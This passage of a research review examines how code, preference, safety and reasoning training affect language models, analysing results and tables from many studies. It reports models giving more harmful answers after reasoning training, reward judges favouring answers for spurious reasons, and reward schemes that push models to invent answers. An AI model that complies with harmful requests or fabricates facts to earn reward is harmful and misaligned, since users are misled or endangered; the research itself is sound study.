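| Mixed | 18.8 | 42.2 | 3.8 | 41.3 |

Twist and colleagues conclude that gains usually peak at intermediate complexity, around 10 for the Qwen models. The table only weakly supports this. With the same problems, scores at all five levels are within a point of each other. With different problems, scores mostly rise with complexity, but the collection has nothing above 11, so we can't tell whether they would eventually fall. The Llama models instead got steadily worse on some tests as complexity rose, while Mistral 7B did best with very simple or very complex code.

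Their most quoted result is that at least one of the five levels of complexity beat the mixed set in 20 of 24 comparisons, or 83%. That is the rate expected by chance. If complexity made no difference, each of the six sets would be equally likely to come first, so at least one of the other five would beat the mixed set five times in six, or 83% of the time.

The gains from code are also uncertain, because the baseline is the same Qwen model fine-tuned on ordinary conversations, not the model as released. This baseline scored 36.3, several points below the models tuned on each set of code. But it also scored 85.3% on GSM8K, while the General-Reasoner project measured 90.9% for the released model, so part of the apparent gain from code may come from conversation training making the baseline worse. The code-tuned models also seem to have been tested on a different set of questions, since all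 their GSM8K scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be on a 200-question test, and most of the baseline scores are not.

Mistral's scores are even harder to interpret. On GSM8K it scored 5% after training on conversations, 60% after training on one set of code and 3.5% after training on another. Differences this large again suggest a problem with the format of the answers. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B scored lower after training on any of the 24 sets of code than after training on conversations.

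### Programs as reasoning exercises

A program shows how to calculate something, but it usually doesn't include a worked example with values. For *CODEI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) created such examples by running about 455,000 functions to produce 3.5 million pairs of inputs and outputs. In half of the exercises, the model gets a function and an input and must predict the output. In the rest, it gets the output instead and must find an input that would produce it. In both cases, the model reasons in ordinary language before answering.

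One function finds the smallest number of coins that add up to an amount. For an amount of 25 and coins worth 1, 4 and 7, the written solution tries three 7s and a 4, compares this with using fewer 7s, and gives the answer as 4 coins. In the reverse exercise, the model starts from the answer 4 and must find an amount and a set of coins that produce it, which takes several guesses.

An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the solutions, and half of its first answers were wrong. Li and colleagues kept the wrong answers because discarding them made results worse, much as Hou and colleagues found with mathematics. For a second version, CodeI/O++, they told DeepSeek-V2.5 which answers were wrong, had it try again, and added the feedback and the new attempt to the training data. It corrected only a tenth of the wrong answers, but the extra text raised the average score.

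Each model then went through the same general instruction tuning. Three of the 14 scores measure the prediction of inputs or outputs, which is close to what the exercises train, so the table also gives averages without them:

| Training before instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Coder 7B: all 14 | Without prediction | Llama 3.1 8B: all 14 | Without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 56.9 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
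| Python files | 54.8 | 56.9 | 49.0 | 53.9 |
| Worked math solutions | 55.2 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| CodeI/O | 57.2 | 59.0 | 51.2 | 54.9 |
| CodeI/O++ | 57.7 | 59.4 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

Plain Python files did not help either model. Both had already been trained on a lot of code, which made up 17% of Llama 3's pretraining data according to Aryabumi and colleagues, so more may have added little. The exercises did help, and most of Qwen's gain remains when the prediction tests are excluded. Without those tests, Llama's gain from the basic version falls from 1.9 points to 0.9. That is less than it gained from worked math solutions, although the math solutions lead because of the two mathematics tests.

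The comparison with plain Python changes two things at once. The exercises are about programs, but unlike the Python files, they also contain millions of passages of reasoning by a capable model. Some of the gain may come from copying that reasoning, whatever its subject.

Later projects have mostly tried to better predict what programs do. *CodeReasoner* (2025) adds reinforcement learning, and its 7-billion-parameter model beat the CodeI/O model by at least 27% at predicting inputs and outputs. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two other projects. Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on records of running Python programs. ExecVerify rewards a model for predicting the next statement to run or the current value of a variable, but it scores these predictions separately, so a model can earn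 rewards for steps that contradict each other. For all of these methods, better prediction of programs is an in-domain gain, and the CodeI/O results show that gains elsewhere can be much smaller.

SWE-RL trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to fix problems in real software projects, rewarding each fix according to how closely it resembled the one the developers had made. The model improved on five kinds of task outside its training, while a version trained by SFT got worse on average. Three of the five were other programming tasks, and the other two were mathematics and general language understanding. As with training on mathematics, learning from its own attempts seems to have preserved the model's other abilities better than copying examples did.

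### What in code does the work

Waheed and colleagues tested which features of code matter by damaging their programming answers and fine-tuning separate models on each version. Some changes affected meaning by replacing variable names with labels such as `var_4`, swapping keywords for nonsense words, or adding comments about astrology or a warning that the code might summon aliens. Others affected structure, for example by removing all spaces and line breaks.

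Damaging the code's structure lowered scores more than changing its comments and names, especially in mathematics and programming, and the difference was larger in bigger models. Misleading comments and strange names did surprisingly little harm. The models learned nearly as well when the explanations were absurd, so they can't have depended much on understanding what each program was for.

Yet the exact syntax doesn't seem to matter. Waheed and colleagues also rewrote the programs as flowcharts and as pseudocode, which keeps the steps and indentation but drops the details of any one language. They count both as changes to structure, but outside code generation, models trained on these versions often did as well as models trained on real code, or better. Models trained on a numbered list of the same steps in plain sentences generally did worst. A layout that shows which steps depend on which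 apparently helped, and pseudocode keeps that layout. Results differed only slightly between programming languages, with Python better for language tasks and languages such as Java and Rust better for mathematics.

The poor results from plain sentences may be compatible with those of CodeI/O, which also uses ordinary language, because the two kinds of prose differ. The numbered lists describe the steps of a procedure, such as "Check if the input is valid", without working through them. The CodeI/O solutions show how particular values move through the procedure to an answer, which is closer to what a reasoning test requires. If this explanation is right, a model can benefit from seeing either the structure of a calculation or the calculation itself, and a description of a program in words provides little of either.

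Training on code has helped most with tasks that resemble code, such as arithmetic, logical formulas and predicting the result of a procedure. It doesn't supply facts, and a large share of code in the training data makes small models worse at ordinary language. If a model has already seen a great deal of code, another few million Python files may add nothing, but exercises in working out what those programs do can still raise its scores by a point or two.

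## General alignment: what it does to reasoning, and what reasoning training does to it

Developers tune models on mathematics and code to improve their reasoning, and on human preferences and safety examples to make them answer helpfully, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. For years, the main worry about this second kind of tuning, called alignment, was how much it reduced the models' abilities, an effect known as the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this effect to Askell and colleagues in 2021. Newer experiments show that training on preferences can also raise reasoning scores, and that training for reasoning can undo some of the alignment.

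### The alignment tax in early models

The first measurements come from models that are now obsolete. When OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, RLHF lowered its scores on translation and reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these drops more by mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training than by strengthening the KL penalty, but InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on some of the tests.

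A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found almost no change in a much stronger model. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after. The average can hide gains on some exams and losses on others.

In *The Poison of Alignment*, Bekbayev, Chun and colleagues (2023) reported large losses, but they used "alignment" more narrowly, to mean training on answers in which the assistant declined users' requests. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on conversations from a chat app and a public collection, then repeated the training without those answers.

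| Test | Llama 2 7B | Tuned with refusals | Tuned without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 45.94 | 45.63 | 49.31 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 32.04 | 34.28 | 35.69 |
| HumanEval | 14.02 | 9.15 | 12.20 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 31.57 | 22.61 | 28.10 |

The biggest relative difference, 33% on HumanEval, amounts to five of its 164 problems. Both versions also did worse than the original Llama 2 on HumanEval and DROP, so the refusals can't explain the whole loss. Refusals made up about a third of the data, and the researchers didn't test removing a third of the conversations at random. A refusal contains little reasoning to learn from, so the result may only show that a third of the training examples were nearly useless.

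### Separating the prompts from the reward

In comparisons of RLHF with RLVR, the prompts and the reward usually both differ, but Yin and colleagues varied them separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, all with PPO, on 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions on many subjects, or chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came from an answer check or from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that never saw the correct answers. For comparison, they also fine-tuned two copies on 5,000 written examples.

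In the table, the AIME score is the average for 2024 to 2026. The AlpacaEval 2 score is the percentage of requests on which a judging model preferred the tested model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, corrected for length.

| Training | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | GPQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 71.6 | 7.7 | 43.4 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement, math | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 43.4 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
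| Reinforcement, math | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Reinforcement, web questions | Answer check | 77.6 | 12.1 | 38.9 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Reinforcement, web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Reinforcement, chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 49.0 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| SFT, math solutions | | 65.8 | 14.8 | 10.1 | 62.2 | 5.2 |
| SFT, conversations | | 46.2 | 2.2 | 30.8 | 64.6 | 2.6 |

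Reinforcement learning on chat raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 0.6-point difference means little, since changing only the random seed in another setup moved the score by two points. Training on mathematics with an answer check did slightly better on AIME, the hardest test, while chat training did far better in conversation. Yin and colleagues conclude that gains in mathematics and code depend little on the prompts or the reward, but that good conversation requires a reward model and open-ended prompts.

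SFT on conversations instead lowered MATH-500 by 25 points and made the model worse even at conversation. This fits the earlier evidence that models lose less when they learn from their own attempts. But the conversations came from a different collection than the chat prompts, so the two runs differ in data as well as method. The GPQA score of 10.1% after SFT on math solutions is also far below chance, which again suggests that the model gave answers the grader couldn't read.

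### How a preference score can improve mathematics

A reward model trained on human preferences may score good solutions highly even without an answer key, since people tend to prefer correct and well-argued answers. The runs on math problems support this, because replacing the answer check with the reward model lowered the MATH-500 score by only one point. Some of the chat prompts were also related to the tests. About 4% (some 220 prompts) concerned mathematics or statistics, and 24% concerned technology and computing.

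The chat training included very little mathematics, yet with only 1,000 prompts the model reached 76.4% on MATH-500 and 83.5% on HumanEval. Such a short run probably made the model better at using what it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it much new mathematics. It probably learned to work through a question in order, state the answer and stop. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the base model hit the length limit on 26% of its answers, compared with 1.4% after chat training.

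Yin and colleagues argue that the reasoning itself improved. They had another model sort the errors on MATH-500, and found that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of problems to 20.0%, while format errors were rare before and after. However, their reasoning errors included endless repetition, stray formatting tokens and answers that only restated the problem, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to finish its answers. The HumanEval scores also depend heavily on format. The model trained on math with an answer check scored 7.3% after one pass through the data and 81.1% four passes later.

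The gains also depended on the starting model. Qwen3-8B-Base behaved much like the 4B version, rising from 68.4% to 81.0% on MATH-500 with chat training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 43.6% to 47.2% with chat training and to 46.8% with mathematics, and its AIME score stayed below 4% in every run. Llama may have gained less because it had already been through alignment tuning and needed less training in how to answer, because it started with less mathematical knowledge, or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations. All the training used answers of at most 3,072 tokens, so it's unclear whether chat training would help a model that reasons at much greater length.

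### When preference training lowers reasoning

General alignment can reduce reasoning ability more in a model that already reasons well. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started from the post-trained Qwen3-8B, which scored 67.6% on AIME 2025, and trained it with RLHF on requests from a public site where people compare chatbots. The reward models were language models that wrote a short judgment before choosing the better of two answers.

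These judges can prefer the right answer for the wrong reason. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly chose the more sympathetic reply, but because it used bullet points. A model trained by such a judge may learn to write more bullet points. Lai and colleagues compared two judges that picked the preferred answer about equally often, 74.7% and 74.1% of the time on one test. The first gave a faulty reason for 59% of its correct choices and the second for 40%. The average score of the model trained with the first judge collapsed even as its reward kept rising, while the scores of the model trained with the second kept improving.

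Researchers usually train a judge by rewarding each correct choice. For R-Align, Lai and colleagues rewarded a correct choice only if the judge's reasons also matched a reference judgment by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The next table shows how training with each judge changed Qwen3-8B's scores. The reasoning average covers GPQA, LiveCodeBench and two years of AIME, and the chat average covers three tests of open-ended requests.

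| Judge | AIME 2025 | Reasoning average | Chat average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 67.6 | 64.2 | 47.4 |
| 8B, no training as a judge | 64.8 | 62.8 | 59.6 |
| 8B, trained on choices only | 58.3 | 59.5 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained on choices and reasons | 64.2 | 62.5 | 66.8 |
| 14B, no training as a judge | 64.1 | 62.6 | 64.4 |
| 14B, trained on choices only | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained on choices and reasons | 67.2 | 63.4 | 69.5 |

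Training with any of the judges lowered the model's reasoning average by one to five points and raised its chat scores by much more. The nine-point fall on AIME 2025 is about three problems on a 30-problem exam. Using an 8B judge trained on reasons avoided most of the loss, but so did using an untrained 8B judge. The trained judge's clear advantage was in chat. At 14B, the trained judge gave better results than the untrained one in both reasoning and chat. However, the model trained with the 8B R-Align judge fell from 32.0% to 26.9% on IFBench, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check.

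The South Korean company NAVER reports a similar loss in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). When it applied RLHF after RLVR, the model's reasoning became slightly worse, even with a fairly strong KL penalty. NAVER instead trained with both methods jointly, mixing problems with checkable answers and requests scored by the reward model in every batch. Each update therefore also rewards correct answers, so the model can't spend hundreds of steps drifting away from correct reasoning. NAVER says this preserved the gains of both methods, but gives no figures for the loss or the recovery.

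Preference training after RLVR did no such damage in Yin and colleagues' experiments. Chat training after math training raised MATH-500 from 79.8% to 83.2%, the best score of any 4B run. Reversing the order lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%. Mixing math and chat prompts in one run, with an answer check for the math, gave 81.0% on MATH-500 and 46.5% on AlpacaEval. The outcome probably differed because the starting model, a 4B base model after 60 steps of training, still had a lot of room to improve.

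Preference training can also affect skills unevenly, which an average can hide. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMs*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further with SFT and then DPO, using data written and judged by several larger models. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 22% to 57%. Its average on four tests of knowledge, code, science and mathematics fell from 52.7% to 50.2% after SFT, then recovered to 51.4% after DPO. But the recovery came almost entirely from GPQA, the science test, where the model had started below chance. Its score on HumanEval, the code test, fell from 66.7% to 57.9% after SFT and to 53.5% after DPO. Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way, ended slightly above its original average.

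### Reasoning lost to safety training

Some of the largest reported losses come from training a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the data, every refusal followed the same short passage of thinking, while in the other, SafeChain, each followed a long chain of thought. They then tested the models on 1,000 new harmful questions and used a moderation model to judge the answers.

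| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on long refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe, but it then reasoned worse than it had before any reasoning training. Training on the long refusals harmed its reasoning less but didn't make it as safe. Huang and colleagues conclude that this trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

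However, their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of safety. Five passes over 1,000 examples with the same short thinking passage could teach a model to think briefly about everything, including mathematics. Testing this would require a set of harmless questions with equally short thinking. The trade-off also varied between the two other models they tried. SafeChain came from a larger relative of the DeepSeek reasoning model in the study, and training on it lowered that model's GPQA score by only one point. This is consistent with training text close to a model's own style doing less damage, although the model's harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA after training on the same data and became no safer.

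Several groups have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement* describes RPSA, which during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes a short period of SFT on safety reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on moderately difficult examples. For RLHF in general, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a comparison by Lin and colleagues in which model merging, which combines the parameters of different models, worked best. The survey adds that a slight loss remained.

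### Refusals lost to reasoning training

Huang and colleagues' results also show that reasoning training can weaken alignment. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions before reasoning training and 60.4% afterwards. Two other reasoning models built from it gave harmful answers to 50.7% and 29.5%. However, the moderation model's definition of harm was broad enough to cover a question that asked only for a swear word in Spanish. Ren and colleagues also found more harmful answers after SFT on long math solutions.

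Almost any further training might weaken a model's refusals, even if it doesn't involve reasoning. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Thinking Backfires* by fine-tuning eight models on mathematics, then on a control dataset that had the same questions but asked the models only to copy earlier text. GPT-4.1 rated the models' answers to harmful requests on a five-point scale, with three or more counted as harmful. The share of harmful answers rose by 5.27 percentage points after the reasoning data and was practically unchanged after the copying, so the wording of the math problems wasn't enough to cause the increase.

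They then looked at what kind of reasoning was responsible. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite long solutions to grade-school problems from GSM8K to include shortcuts, such as confirming a first guess without checking it or following only part of the instructions. For comparison, it also rewrote the solutions to remove these shortcuts. The table gives the change in harmful answers in percentage points.

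| Model | Original GSM8K solutions | Long solutions without shortcuts | Long solutions with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.7 | −5.7 | +22.2 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | +5.8 | −6.8 | +21.3 |
| Mistral-7B | +11.3 | +0.3 | +7.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | +0.3 | +1.0 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −0.1 | −2.1 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | +0.7 | −0.7 | +5.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +14.2 | +29.2 | +36.0 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.4 | −0.7 | +4.6 |

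Training on careful solutions made harmful answers less common in five of the eight models, so learning mathematics doesn't have to weaken refusals. However, it raised Mixtral's rate of harmful answers by 29 points. Training on the shortcuts raised the rate in every model, though hardly at all in the smallest. With the original solutions, the rate changed by less than a point in four models, so the average increase comes from the other four.

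Yan and colleagues also conclude that harder problems do more damage, but what they call difficulty is closer to the number of steps in a solution. They base the conclusion on GSM8K raising the rate by about five points on average and MATH-500 by only one, yet MATH-500's competition problems are harder than GSM8K's word problems by most standards.

Some of the loss appears only when a model writes out its reasoning. Qwen3-32B, whose chain of thought can be turned on or off, gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests with it off and 23.1% with it on. The parameters were the same in both cases, so the difference can't come from training. Yan and colleagues found that the long reasoning tended to cover how to carry out the request, for example by planning a detailed tutorial, and to leave out whether the request was harmful.

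### Following instructions

A reasoning model may solve a problem and still not give the answer in the form the user asked for. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combined 420 math problems with one to three requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit, an answer in Chinese or no commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3-14B, met every requirement for only 50.7% of the prompts. Adding the requirements also lowered its share of correct answers from 71.4% to 64.3%.

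Among the 23 models in Fu and colleagues' table, those that solved more problems generally followed instructions better, with a correlation of about 0.77. This doesn't fit the conflict that the researchers describe between reasoning and obedience. Older models trained specifically for mathematics did badly at both. Some models were exceptions to the pattern, such as Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which solved 65.5% of the problems when no requirements were attached but met all the requirements for only 15.5% of the prompts.

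Comparing a model before and after training is a better test. Fu and colleagues report that both SFT and reinforcement learning for reasoning made models worse at following instructions, especially as their chains of thought grew longer. They suggest that a long chain of thought puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. Limiting its length made models follow instructions better but solve fewer problems.

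Other evidence suggests that the effect depends on the training method and the starting model. In Huan and colleagues' experiments, SFT caused large losses on IFEval, while the model trained with reinforcement learning lost nothing. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a base model's AlpacaEval score from 4.3% to 29.9%, because a base model has fewer assistant habits to lose than one that has already been through alignment tuning.

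As with refusals, the chain of thought can weaken instruction following without any change in training. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) reports this effect of asking for explicit reasoning, based on tests of 15 models. One remedy it proposes is a classifier that decides when a request needs reasoning. Users have even less control over the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) gave open models instructions about the chain of thought, such as which language to use or how long it should be, and even the best model complied less than 25% of the time.

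### Factual reliability

Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also reward guessing. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $p$, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead cost $c$, guessing would pay only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c},$$

so with a cost of 1 the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Some reward schemes make the problem worse. In Yin and colleagues' runs on web questions, a wrong answer earned 0, but a response without a readable final answer earned −0.5. Unless the model put "I don't know" in the place for an answer, it did better to invent one.

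*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites two studies in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to abstain, even on questions that had no answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models stated more false or invented facts in their reasoning after training that scored only their final answers. Such training does not penalize a false step if the final answer is right.

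The evidence of a general loss of factual reliability is weaker than the evidence on refusals. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) compares reasoning models with the models they came from, but developers had trained them in different ways, so the comparisons can't show which part of the training caused any difference. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 58 sources and finds no comparison under matched conditions that establishes that a particular change improved reasoning while making a model less factually reliable.

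Rewarding more than the final answer may avoid the loss. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* proposes a method that checks the individual steps and adjusts the advantage of each step's tokens according to whether the step is factual. The method made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct better at mathematics and reduced their hallucinations.

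## New methods or better use of old ones

It is unclear whether the model that Ren and colleagues trained on an arithmetic game learned new habits or made better use of old ones. The same question arises for RLVR, where the model learns only from its own attempts. RLVR reinforces only methods the model has used at least once. But the model changes as it trains, so it may later write solutions that the base model would almost never have written.

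### The case that RLVR adds nothing new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that current RLVR makes models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason. They compared models before and after RLVR on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, for k up to 1,024. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested two programming models and a model that solves problems with images.

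The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. Even trained models that led by nearly 30% with one attempt on the AIME competition eventually fell behind.

A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and the other in 1%. After training, it solves the easier one in 90% of attempts and never solves the harder one. Its pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but its pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

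Yue and colleagues found the same pattern within a single training run. Pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The base model could solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model could. They also found that the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own most typical solutions. This test covered only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence about methods that appear rarely.

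The result was different for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned model beat its base model however many attempts both were given. Training on a stronger model's solutions can therefore teach a model methods it lacked.

### What would follow

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the gains from RLVR are real, because reliability is useful in itself. They compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and each left a gap of more than 40 points between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256, so there was still a lot of reliability to gain.

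The claim matters more to a developer who wants a model to solve problems that its base model can't. If the claim is right, more RLVR of the current kind won't achieve this, and the developer needs better pretraining, a stronger teacher or a different kind of reinforcement learning.

Whether a model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every proof. But if it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has less than a 10% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts. Training that made the solution the model's usual answer would in practice create a new ability, even though the base model could in principle have written it.

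### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Another objection is that many of the base model's successes may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the *DAPO* recipe. The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

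The trained model's lead did not last on MATH-500 or on AMC23, an easier competition, because the base model found properly reasoned solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers had prepared it badly for physics problems with answers in many forms.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions themselves, choosing problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it did so for five of the six problems they could judge. These checks cover very few problems, but they are more trustworthy than those of an 8-billion-parameter judge, which may also approve tidy solutions more readily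 than terse ones.

Programming gives a better test, since a program that passes every test case is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. Yue and colleagues saw the base models overtake the trained ones on programming problems too, so luck can't explain the whole pattern. But Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron, whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems.

Rewarding only the final answer can still improve the reasoning, as Wen and colleagues show with a short proof. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, GRPO, the algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem, gives them these average advantages:

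$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $p$ is 0.2, $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.1, sound attempts average about +1.5 and flawed ones about −0.4. Training then makes sound reasoning more common, although no one has checked it. If flawed reasoning reached the right answer more often than sound reasoning, training would favour the flaws instead.

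The proof doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, because it assumes that some of the model's attempts are already sound. If $p$ is zero, training has no sound reasoning to reinforce.

### Problems gained and problems lost

Liu, Diao and colleagues suspected, according to Wen and colleagues, that earlier experiments had often stayed within one subject and stopped before the model had explored much. Their paper *ProRL* (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve and produced new patterns of reasoning. But it also reported that pass@k fell on some tasks and that the gains came mainly where the base model had done badly.

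Longer training on one subject can reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

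They also tracked individual problems on three tests that the model hadn't trained on. The base model had failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the problems and solved the other 711 at least once. The next table shows how these results had changed by the end of training. It counts correct attempts after training for gains and before training for losses.

| Correct attempts out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
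|---|---|---|
| At least one | 38 | 152 |
| At least two | 17 | 91 |
| At least five | 3 | 32 |

Many of the gains could be chance. If a model's ability hasn't changed and it solves a problem once in two batches of 256 attempts, the success is equally likely to fall in either batch. A second batch from the untouched base model would therefore also solve some problems that the first batch missed. If the model solves a problem five times, the chance that all five successes fall in the later batch is only about 3%. The evidence for losses is much stronger, but some of the gains are probably real, since 70 problems had become solvable by the second pass, before the model lost the ability to solve many of them with further training.

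Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 12.5%, and at that rate it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the model's output to the solutions it already produces most often.

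Training only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Standard GRPO gets no training signal from such problems, but this version penalised every wrong attempt, which left more probability for other approaches. Many of the problems were within the model's reach, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

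A refined version, which gives the most weight to rarely solved problems, improved pass@1 on all four tests and kept pass@256 at or above the base model's level. It mostly prevented losses in pass@256, where the only large gain was on AIME 2025, from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a small amount of help to solve problems it never solved on its own. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times. A stronger model then wrote solutions for ten problems that the model rarely solved and ten that it never solved. They fine-tuned the model on these 20 solutions, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, testing the model again in each round.

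Across five models and three mathematics tests, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by half a point. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which their base models had failed all 256 attempts, but failed to solve 38 problems that the base models had solved. One of the five counts of unsolved problems doesn't match the published scores. It gives 86 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the scores imply 53. The other four models still solved 173 of 452 cases.

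The low starting scores are a bigger concern. Qwen3-8B solved only 20.3% of MATH-500 in one attempt, although Yin and colleagues measured 68.4% for the base version of the same model. The DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions scored 15.2%. These scores suggest that the models often reached the length limit or gave answers that the grader couldn't read, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish an answer. Because the training used a teacher's solutions, the result doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a teacher can widen the range of problems a student model can solve. It suggests that a few dozen solutions may be enough.

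### Agents that search in several steps

Extra attempts may be a poorer substitute for training when a model has to act in several steps. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model must search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. If the model can search only once per attempt, trying again won't help.

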